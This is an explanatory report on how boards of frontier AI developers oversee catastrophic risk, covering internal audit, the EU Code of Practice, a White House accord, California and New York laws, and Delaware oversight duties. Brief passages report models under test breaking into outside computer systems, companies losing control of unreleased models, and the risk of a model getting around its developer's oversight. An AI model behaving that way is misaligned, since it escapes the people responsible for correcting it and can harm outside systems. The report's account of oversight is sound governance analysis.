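# Board oversight of systemic risk at frontier AI companies: the information boards need and the audits that check it

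## Who oversees risk in a frontier AI company

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. As in other companies, executives run the business and a board of directors oversees the executives. Regulators and researchers now expect these boards to oversee catastrophic risk as well, which is the chance that a model causes harm on a very large scale, either by helping someone or on its own. Most of the methods and vocabulary for this oversight come from banking and accounting.

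### Frontier models and systemic risk

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so the group changes as models improve. Regulators need something easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to European Commission guidance last updated in July 2026. The amount of computation is a rough measure of capability, but a company can count it before anyone has tested the model.

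The Act also gives systemic risk a legal definition, set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies and users that build on the model. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so an unlikely but very grave harm can qualify. Bankers use "systemic risk" differently, to mean the danger that one firm's failure brings down others.

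In practice, developers concentrate on a few risks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the common grouping: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and models that act autonomously in harmful ways. The paper adds that a company's own failings, such as weak access controls or a flawed safety process, can make a catastrophe more likely and more severe, and that tests of the model mostly miss these failings. They are the best reason to involve a board, because directors can do something about a badly run company even though they cannot improve a model's behaviour.

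The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But as Gomez and colleagues point out, an unreleased model can still lead to harm if staff misuse it, someone steals it, or it takes harmful actions while working inside the company. A board that looks only at public releases will not see internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own models.

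### What a board does that management does not

Management decides what to build, hires staff, runs tests and releases the product. The board sets strategic priorities, is responsible for overseeing risk, and can replace the chief executive. In cyber security, the UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* asks directors to agree which senior person owns cyber risk, define how much of that risk the organisation will accept, and gain assurance that a plan exists to stay within that limit. Directors are not expected to do the technical work themselves. The equivalent for a frontier developer is a risk tolerance, a statement of how much risk the company may run that is precise enough for someone to check.

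The body that oversees risk differs by country. A US corporation has a single board, which delegates the running of the company to officers. The chief executive normally sits on the board and in many companies also chairs it. Most of the other directors come from outside the company and have other jobs. A large German company has a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers, and nobody may sit on both.

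Not all of Europe follows the German pattern, so EU law calls the overseers the "management body in its supervisory function". The phrase comes from the EU's main banking directive, where the "management body" is the body or bodies that national law puts in charge of a bank, and the "supervisory function" is the role of overseeing and monitoring management's decisions. A 2024 amendment, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)663* (2024), added the counterpart term "management function" for the role of directing the institution. Because the phrase describes a role, the people it covers depend on how the company's board is structured. In Germany they are the supervisory board, while in a company with one board they are that board when it is checking on management rather than making management's decisions.

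The European Banking Authority takes the same approach in its guidance. Its *Consultation Paper on Draft revised Guidelines on internal governance under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2025) covers single boards, dual boards and other structures without preferring any of them. *Response to consultation on revised Guidelines on internal governance under CRD* argued that this neutrality did not go far enough, because assigning duties to individuals undermines directors' shared responsibility where they exercise both functions collectively. The final guidelines, which A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026) summarises, are less prescriptive than the draft about recording individual duties.

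The EBF, the banks' trade association, notes that the banking directive now bars the person who chairs a bank's supervisory function from also serving as its chief executive. The rule does not bind AI companies, but it shows that bank regulators see combining the two roles as a serious problem.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU's voluntary code for the most capable models, brought the banking phrase into AI governance. It also allows "another suitable independent body" to oversee risk. Either can be called a "supervisory body" for convenience.

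### Why directors know so little

Whatever the structure, outside directors work part time. They learn about the company from papers and presentations, nearly all prepared by the executives whose work they are supposed to judge. Schuett describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which the board (the principal) is legally responsible for risk oversight, while the executives (its agents) do the work and hold the information. Executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. The board can also be misled without anyone lying, because a manager who sincerely believes a model is safe will pick the charts that support that belief.

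The EBA lists weak oversight by supervisory bodies within banks as a contributing factor in the financial crisis, and suggests that directors might not have understood how complex the business was or what risks it ran. It says poor governance was closely associated with the crisis but does not call it a direct trigger. Directors of frontier AI companies are in a harder position, because the people who build the models cannot always predict which capabilities will appear or when.

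The best-known AI example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Altman returned as chief executive, and several directors who had voted to dismiss him left. Schuett treats the press accounts with caution and does not claim that better internal checks would have changed the outcome. Still, the episode shows how much a board's trust in its information can matter, since the directors took the most drastic step open to them.

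A board can reduce this dependence by recruiting directors with technical knowledge, talking to staff below the top level, or hiring outside experts. Large companies have mostly settled on a permanent internal team that tells the board how far it can rely on what management reports.

### One test, followed to the boardroom

That team is part of the three lines model, the Institute of Internal Auditors' scheme for dividing up risk management. One group runs the activity and is responsible for its risks, another supports and monitors that group, and a third independently audits both. A hypothetical but typical case shows how the three groups work together.

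Suppose a developer has trained a new model. The developer's safety framework, its written policy for assessing and limiting systemic risks, requires it to test before release whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. This test is a control, which is any measure meant to reduce a risk. It might combine questions written by specialists with harmless stand-in tasks that novices attempt with and without the model's help. If the result exceeds a set threshold, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. Gomez and colleagues report that by December 2025, recent frontier models had already crossed new thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections under the developers' own frameworks.

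The research and product teams run the test. They are the first line of defense, and they are responsible for the risk because their work creates it. They know the model better than anyone, but they also want to release it. Schuett warns that people in this position may play down a worrying result, consciously or not.

A risk team, known as the second line, oversees the researchers who test the model. It reports to an executive who isn't responsible for releasing products, often called a chief risk officer. The team helps set the test method and checks whether the researchers tested the version they plan to release and tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do. If the team and the researchers disagree, the risk officer can take the matter to the chief executive. But the risk officer is still part of management, and a chief executive in a hurry can overrule or sideline them.

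Internal audit, the third line, does not run the test or approve the release. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board. The auditors review how the other two groups did their work. They might check whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the score, whether the risk team's objections reached the person who made the decision, and whether earlier releases had the same problems. Outside assessors can examine any of this more independently.

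The results then go to a board committee, a small group of directors who oversee one area. The chief risk officer tells the committee how large the risk is, for example that the model scored below the threshold with some margin. The chief audit executive tells it how much to trust that report. The auditors may have found that at two of the last five releases, the researchers had tested an earlier version of the model than the one they shipped. A director with no training in biology can act on that finding. The committee can ask for a new test on the right version and ask the auditors to confirm that the test took place.

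Most listed companies have adopted the scheme, according to Schuett, and it is especially popular in finance. Bank supervisors ask for much the same thing. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes standards that call for checks and balances among the board, senior management and the risk, compliance and internal audit functions. The model has critics, and it often fails in practice because companies don't keep the lines separate. An AI developer could easily make this mistake. If a safety research team designs the biological test, runs it and then advises on the release, it does the work of both the first and second lines, and nobody challenges it until the internal auditors review its work. The auditors' independence is not guaranteed either, and Schuett lists capture by senior management among internal audit's main limitations.

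A board that receives uncoordinated reports from compliance staff, internal auditors and outside firms can suffer what auditors call assurance fatigue, and important risks can still go unchecked. The usual remedy is for the chief audit executive to track who has checked what.

### Evaluation, compliance review and audit

People in AI often use "evaluation" and "audit" as if they meant the same thing. For a director the difference is large.

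A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. In the example, it produces the score on the biological test. It provides little information about the company. Its results can also be misleading about the model, because a model may behave differently in the world than in a laboratory, and because most evaluations record what a model does but not why.

A compliance reviewer checks whether a company followed its rules, such as whether it ran the biological test its framework requires before release and whether the right person signed the decision. A company can pass this review even if the test itself is useless. Schuett worries about this kind of box-ticking, in which staff meet the wording of a safety framework but miss its purpose.

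In an audit, an auditor gathers evidence about an object and judges it against criteria fixed beforehand, as when an accounting firm checks a company's accounts against a recognised accounting standard. The object can be a model, a security system or the way a company makes decisions, and the evidence may include evaluation results and compliance findings. Internal audit, in the sense that matters to boards, covers both compliance and whether the controls are adequate for the risk. AI researchers also use "internal audit" more loosely, for any check that a company does on itself. That would include a research team reviewing its own model, which would not give the board the independence that a formal internal audit function is meant to provide.

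It is not always clear which organisations count as auditors. METR, a research organisation that has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, does not regard itself as an auditor, but Schuett classes it as one because those companies commissioned it to examine their models. The label matters less than what the organisation examined, because directors cannot learn from a model test whether their company's release process works unless the testers also examined that process.

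### What an assurance statement covers

An audit provides assurance, which is an independent, evidence-based statement about whether controls are adequate and working. A control is adequate if it would reduce the risk when carried out properly, and it is working if people actually carry it out properly every time. A biological-risk test that uses only written questions is inadequate for a model that customers will connect to search engines and laboratory software, even if staff run it exactly as designed. An adequate test is not working if a team under deadline pressure runs it a week after launch.

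Auditors can judge a control's design from documents, interviews and a single walk through the process, but they need records over time to judge whether it operates as designed. For this reason, SOC 2 reports, which technology companies commission on their security controls, come in two types. A Type 1 report covers design at one date, while a Type 2 report also covers operation over a period of months.

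Release tests are awkward to audit because they happen so seldom. Gomez and colleagues cite roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that pace, an auditor has three or four cases to examine in a year, while an auditor of invoices would have thousands. Controls that run all the time, such as limits on who can open the files of an unreleased model, leave many more records.

Auditors can also give two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the level used in an ordinary audit of annual accounts, the auditor collects enough evidence to conclude that the control operated effectively throughout the year, though this is still not a guarantee. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, mostly asking questions and looking for anomalies, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that the control had failed. The two conclusions can sound alike in a board paper, but the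 second may mean either that the control worked or that the auditor did not look very far.

Even reasonable assurance is limited by the criteria the auditor uses. Accountants have had generations to agree on what proper accounts look like, but methods for evaluating frontier models are still new. An auditor can therefore establish with some confidence that a developer ran its biological test on every release, but with much less confidence that the test would detect a dangerous model.

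## What laws and public commitments require of boards

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives the most detailed account of what a frontier developer's board should do about systemic risk. In September 2026, six companies signed a similar but much shorter accord at the White House. California and New York have passed laws that touch on internal governance, and members of Congress have proposed making outside audits compulsory. All of these apply to companies rather than to individual directors. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors can be personally liable, but only for extreme failures.

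### The four responsibilities in the EU Code

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divide the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. They appear in Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter, which came out in July 2025:

- Oversight: overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk.
- Ownership: managing the risks themselves, and the response to serious incidents.
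- Support and monitoring: helping the people who own the risks, and checking on them.
- Assurance: telling the supervisory body whether the company's processes and safeguards are adequate.

The Code's division of responsibility follows the three lines model, with the board placed above it. A signatory may divide the work to suit its structure, but the Code describes one arrangement that automatically counts as compliance. Under that arrangement, a specific committee of the supervisory body, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees the risks. The executives who run research or product development own them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors those executives and must have no responsibility for research or products. A chief audit executive or similar person provides assurance, with help from an internal audit function "or equivalent" and from outside assessors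 "as appropriate".

A company that departs from this model can still comply, but it has to show that its own division of duties is clear and suits the risks. Even a company that follows the model has a lot of freedom. Commitment 8 sets no minimum number of committee meetings and does not require any director to understand AI. It allows a "relevant sub-committee" to be responsible for assurance, so directors could end up vouching for controls to their own colleagues. The Code also does not require the board to approve the safety framework, and leaves the choice of approver to the company's own procedures.

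Commitment 8 calls for assurance that processes and safeguards are adequate, but not that people are carrying them out. Elsewhere, the Code requires signatories to assess at least once a year whether they have kept to their frameworks, and to record any lapses and the reasons for them, but they make this assessment themselves. A board that wants independent evidence that its controls are working will have to ask for more than Commitment 8 requires.

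The Code sets lighter requirements for small and medium-sized firms and for small mid-caps, the EU's next size category. One director can handle oversight instead of a committee. One person in senior management must support and monitor risk management, but the Code does not repeat the rule that this person stay out of research and product work. Instead of having an internal audit function, the board periodically assesses the company's risk management itself, for example by approving the yearly assessment of the framework. EU law defines these categories by headcount and finances, with an upper limit of 750 employees for small mid-caps. A well-funded laboratory with a few hundred staff and little revenue might therefore qualify even if its model were among the world's most dangerous.

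Commitment 8 also covers resources and culture. Management bodies must monitor whether the people responsible for systemic risk have enough staff, funding, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety researchers need the same scarce chips as the teams that train and sell models. The Code gives no figures, so a committee has to judge what is enough.

Signatories must take "appropriate measures" to promote a culture with a balanced approach to risk. The Code lists signs of success, including leaders who explain the framework to staff, anonymous surveys in which employees report that they feel able to raise concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. Other signs are a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy and the absence of retaliation against staff who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. These are examples rather than separate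 obligations, but a director could ask for most of them as evidence, and management would find it hard to make the survey results look better than they are.

Each framework must describe who holds which responsibility. The signatory must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving the framework. The office can also ask for records of key risk management decisions. The public may see only a summary.

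### Who signed, and what the EU can enforce

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and Nvidia are not on the list. The safety chapter is relevant only to companies whose models pose systemic risk, and many of the signatories are too small for it to affect them.

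Signing the Code is optional, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article does not mention boards. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it meets these duties, while a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Samwald and colleagues note that following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, even for signatories.

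The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models put on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

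Commitment 8 does not require every frontier developer to have a board committee. The Commission could fine a company only for breaching the Act, not simply for having no risk committee. But it could treat the missing committee as evidence that the company had not properly assessed or mitigated its risks.

### Models that never reach the market

Under the Code's strictest deadlines, a signatory must complete a full assessment of systemic risk before it places a model on the market, and must give the AI Office a Model Report, its main safety document, by the same date. These deadlines may never take effect if the company keeps the model for its own use.

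The Code requires signatories to take into account the models they are developing and using when they write their frameworks. They must also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they set in advance, such as a given amount of training computation. A worrying result can trigger a full assessment. But the company chooses when to test and judges the results, so a committee that waits for release assessments could go months without a full assessment of the company's most capable model.

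The scope of the Act itself is open to argument. Its preamble exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption probably covers a model that only helps researchers plan experiments, but it may not cover one that writes much of the code for a commercial product.

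In an open letter to US senators on 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and several consumer and AI safety organisations called for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). They accused AI companies of not being fully transparent about incidents in which the companies lost control of unreleased models.

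### The White House accord

Two weeks later President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. It followed a run of incidents in which models under test had broken into outside computer systems. As Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

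- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The controls should also keep models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls are operating as intended and whether staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working.
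- An independent committee of the board that oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, all as chief executives. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several people who attended the meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have accepted the safety commitments in both the accord and the EU Code. Meta and Nvidia have accepted only the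 accord, and Microsoft and Amazon only the Code.

For Meta's and Nvidia's boards, then, the accord is the more important of the two, but it is only a page long. It creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The companies promised to meet regularly to work out standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

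The accord also had no deadlines when the companies signed it. The first ones came out of a meeting on 3 December 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place, all by 31 December. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance with the accord. The September reports had named xAI, but the White House named SpaceX, which bought xAI earlier in 2026.

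Directors can check whether the company meets these dates, but most are deadlines for starting work. As Faisal noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026), the companies must hire an auditor by the end of December but have no deadline for completing an audit and face no penalty for being late. Board committees could therefore meet in January before any auditor has tested a control, which would leave them reviewing plans and management's own account of progress.

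The table sets the accord beside the four responsibilities in the Code.

| Responsibility in the EU Code | Who holds it in the Code's model arrangement | Closest part of the accord | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory body, or another independent body | Independent board committee | The accord expects the committee to make sure that problems get fixed |
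| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Internal controls | The accord lists what to control but assigns no executive to own the risk |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for research or products | Internal team, in part | The accord has no rule separating the team from research and product work |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive or similar, with internal audit and outside help as appropriate | Internal team and external auditor | The accord always expects an outside assessor, while the Code calls for one "as appropriate" |

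The accord's internal team looks like internal audit if it reports to the board, but is closer to a risk team if it reports to an executive. In the second case, the company would have no independent auditor of its own. A company could satisfy the accord either way, so a director should find out who hires the head of the team and who sets that person's pay.

The two documents also differ in that assurance under the Code concerns whether safeguards are adequate, while the accord's auditors assess whether the controls are working as intended. The four developers that have accepted both documents could resolve this difference by asking their auditors to assess both.

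### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue.

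A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure people carry out the rest of it. The statute does not define those practices further, and it does not require a board committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit function. The developer must also describe how it uses third parties to assess its risks and safeguards, but legislators dropped an earlier proposal to require annual audits starting in 2030.

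A developer must follow its framework, so the framework's descriptions of board oversight have some legal force. If a developer writes that a board committee will review every major release, and then releases a model without that review, it has broken the law as well as its own policy. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. However, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less board oversight in its framework.

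SB 53 contains one rule about what directors must see. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The rule does not require the company to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

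The rule covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices something alarming may have no right to use the channel. Quarterly sharing can also be too slow. If an employee objects to a release just after one quarterly report, the company could release the model before any director reads the objection. The law sets only a minimum, so a board can avoid this delay by asking to see urgent reports at once.

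SB 53 also covers models that a company has not released. The framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. This goes further than the release deadlines in the EU Code. A board committee could ask for the same summaries, which the company must already prepare.

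Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. It uses the same computation and revenue thresholds and also requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal governance. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, the act does not require developers to send employees' reports to directors.

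### Federal bills on independent audits

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to undergo an independent audit. The bill that has come closest to requiring one is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to a broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

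The bill's requirements would vary with the size of the developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors' summary lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. Like the two state laws, the bill applies above 10^26 operations. OpenAI has endorsed the bill's central idea of compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

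The sponsors have not settled what would happen to state laws. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws if they protected the public more than the federal one. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California's rule on reports to directors concerns staff disclosures, which fall outside those three areas, so it might have survived under the original wording too.

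The length of any ban on state rules is also in dispute. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, who objects to the proposal's three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, the industry's representative on the same panel, argued that companies need one consistent national standard.

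Senators have discussed a different approach, in which the government would do some of the auditing. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes talks on a "duty of care" that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and considered the measure unlikely to succeed because Trump had suggested that existing powers were sufficient. ARI and its allies want audits to be mandatory and independent, and want the government, not the companies, to set the standards.

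Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and pending bills will lapse if they do not pass before the new Congress opens in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report strong interest in investigating AI companies but no clear plan yet for legislation. The state laws remain in force. The Trump administration has tried to weaken such laws, and a December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. But as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, none of the main federal attempts to override them has been a statute.

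### Delaware's duty of oversight

Company law in the United States is mostly state law, and Delaware's courts have the most influence on it. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

Delaware's duty of oversight dates from a 1996 ruling by its Court of Chancery on Caremark International, a health-care company. Caremark had paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of paying doctors to send it patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an information and reporting system that gives them what they need in time. He added that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would make them liable.

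The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, which includes ignoring the warnings, or "red flags", that it produces. Either way, they must have known that they were not doing their job. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had compliance staff and a system of reports to the board, even though the system had missed the problem.

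The ruling also classed a failure of oversight as a breach of the duty of loyalty rather than the duty of care. Delaware companies can, and commonly do, excuse their directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

For years plaintiffs almost always lost these cases at the first stage. *Marchand v. Barnhill*, in 2019, showed that they could get further. The case followed a 2015 listeria outbreak, caused by ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell Creameries, in which three people died. According to the shareholder's complaint, managers had repeatedly received positive listeria test results in the two years before the recall, some from an outside laboratory. Government inspectors had also found sanitation failures at the company's plants. The board's minutes contained no sign that managers had passed any of this on, though they did record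 that a recent outside sanitation audit "went well".

Blue Bell had cleaning manuals, government inspections and outside auditors, and the defendants argued that these amounted to a system. The Supreme Court disagreed, because they all operated at management level. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The case later settled for $60 million.

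The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had engineers and internal groups that reviewed safety, but the complaint described no regular way for their findings to reach the directors. Employees' complaints, including those about aircraft safety and pressure to keep up production, also had no route to the board. Problems with MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, stayed with management. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee concentrated on financial risks. Executives mentioned safety to the board at their own discretion.

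The Boeing ruling covered both kinds of breach. The court found it plausible that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash. It found it equally plausible that directors ignored a red flag afterwards, because they treated the crash largely as a publicity and legal problem and accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In both cases the judges decided only whether the suit could go ahead, so they took the shareholders' version of events as true. Neither case went to trial.

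In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. The duty covers their own areas of responsibility and includes reporting red flags upward. A chief risk officer who knowingly kept a serious failure from the board could therefore face a claim.

### Why most claims fail

A shareholder who brings an oversight claim normally sues on the company's behalf. The board usually controls whether the company sues, so the shareholder must persuade the court that the directors could not fairly decide whether the company should sue them. Showing that a disaster happened or that the board did its job badly is not enough. The shareholder usually needs specific facts suggesting bad faith, and has to produce them before getting access to witnesses or most internal documents.

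Shareholders get their best evidence by using their right to inspect company records. In 2025 Delaware narrowed this right mainly to formal documents such as board minutes and the papers that directors received, so what goes into a board pack matters even more. In Blue Bell's case, it helped the shareholder that the minutes showed no regular discussion of safety. A committee that meets regularly, discusses safety and records the discussion will be much harder to sue, even if its members understand little of what they hear.

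A case about the software company SolarWinds shows how little the law can require of a board's oversight. Hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's product and used it to get into customers' systems. The board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, and shareholders complained that neither had reported to the full board on the subject for about two years before the attack. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim. The oversight may have been poor, but a committee existed and had received a briefing, and the complaint did not show bad faith. The court also noted that the shareholders had not accused SolarWinds of breaking any law that required better security.

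That last point limits how far the duty applies to AI. Successful claims have mostly involved companies that broke the law or neglected safety in a heavily regulated business. Courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging business risks, such as a bank's exposure to bad mortgages. When few laws covered frontier AI, directors could argue that the danger from a powerful model was that kind of risk.

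### The duty at AI developers

SB 53 weakens that argument, since a large developer that ignores its published framework is now breaking the law. The $1 million fine is trivial for a company of this size, but Delaware law forbids directors from knowingly letting the company break the law, even if it can easily afford the fines. If a committee learned that researchers were skipping a test the framework requires and did not stop them, the committee would be in far more danger from shareholder lawsuits than the company would be from California's attorney general.

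In 2022, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton advised boards to pay particular attention to their oversight duties where AI had become a mission-critical compliance risk. They were writing mainly for companies that use AI, but the argument is stronger for companies that build it. Models are roughly as central to Anthropic's business as ice cream was to Blue Bell's. According to Basu, Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus for a public share offering that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Given that warning, its directors could hardly claim that safety was a side issue. Directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would have a little more room to argue this because Alphabet has many other businesses.

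The White House accord and the EU Code may make it harder to bring an oversight claim like the one in Blue Bell. Once a company has a safety committee, an internal team and an outside auditor, a shareholder can no longer argue that it has no reporting system. Any dispute would then be about whether directors ignored the reports they received. More reports would make it easier to prove that directors knew about the risks. Directors who do not intend to act on an audit may be better off legally if they never receive it, which is one reason to make outside audits compulsory.

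OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This requirement protects a board that delays a profitable model for safety, because shareholders would struggle to argue that profit should have come first. The duty of oversight also applies to these boards. But the statute does not specify how much weight directors must give safety, and courts will generally accept any informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person could have made.

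The form also gives the public no way to enforce the promise. People harmed by a model could not sue the directors for failing to balance their interests, because only shareholders can bring that claim. Those shareholders must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, at which 2% of the company would be worth over $40 billion. A listing would therefore make such a suit much easier to bring. An ordinary oversight claim has no such minimum, but any damages would go to the company, not to the people its model had harmed.

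## Which board bodies oversee the leading developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some power over safety to a body that ordinary shareholders do not elect. At OpenAI, this body is a committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Anthropic has an independent trust that elects directors, and its board also has a small safety committee. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, rely on conventional boards, which must divide their time between AI safety and everything else a large company's board oversees.

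### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter became its chair. Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and, according to OpenAI, works mainly on AI safety, alignment and robustness.

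The committee's present powers date from OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the commercial company, OpenAI Group, by keeping the right to appoint and replace its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had spent about a year reviewing the plan. They agreed not to oppose it on terms that included these:

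- The committee belongs to the Foundation's board but oversees safety and security across the whole of OpenAI.
- It can require extra safeguards, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair may not be a director of the commercial company, but can attend that board's meetings and receive its papers.
- Within a year, a second Foundation director must also stay off the commercial board.
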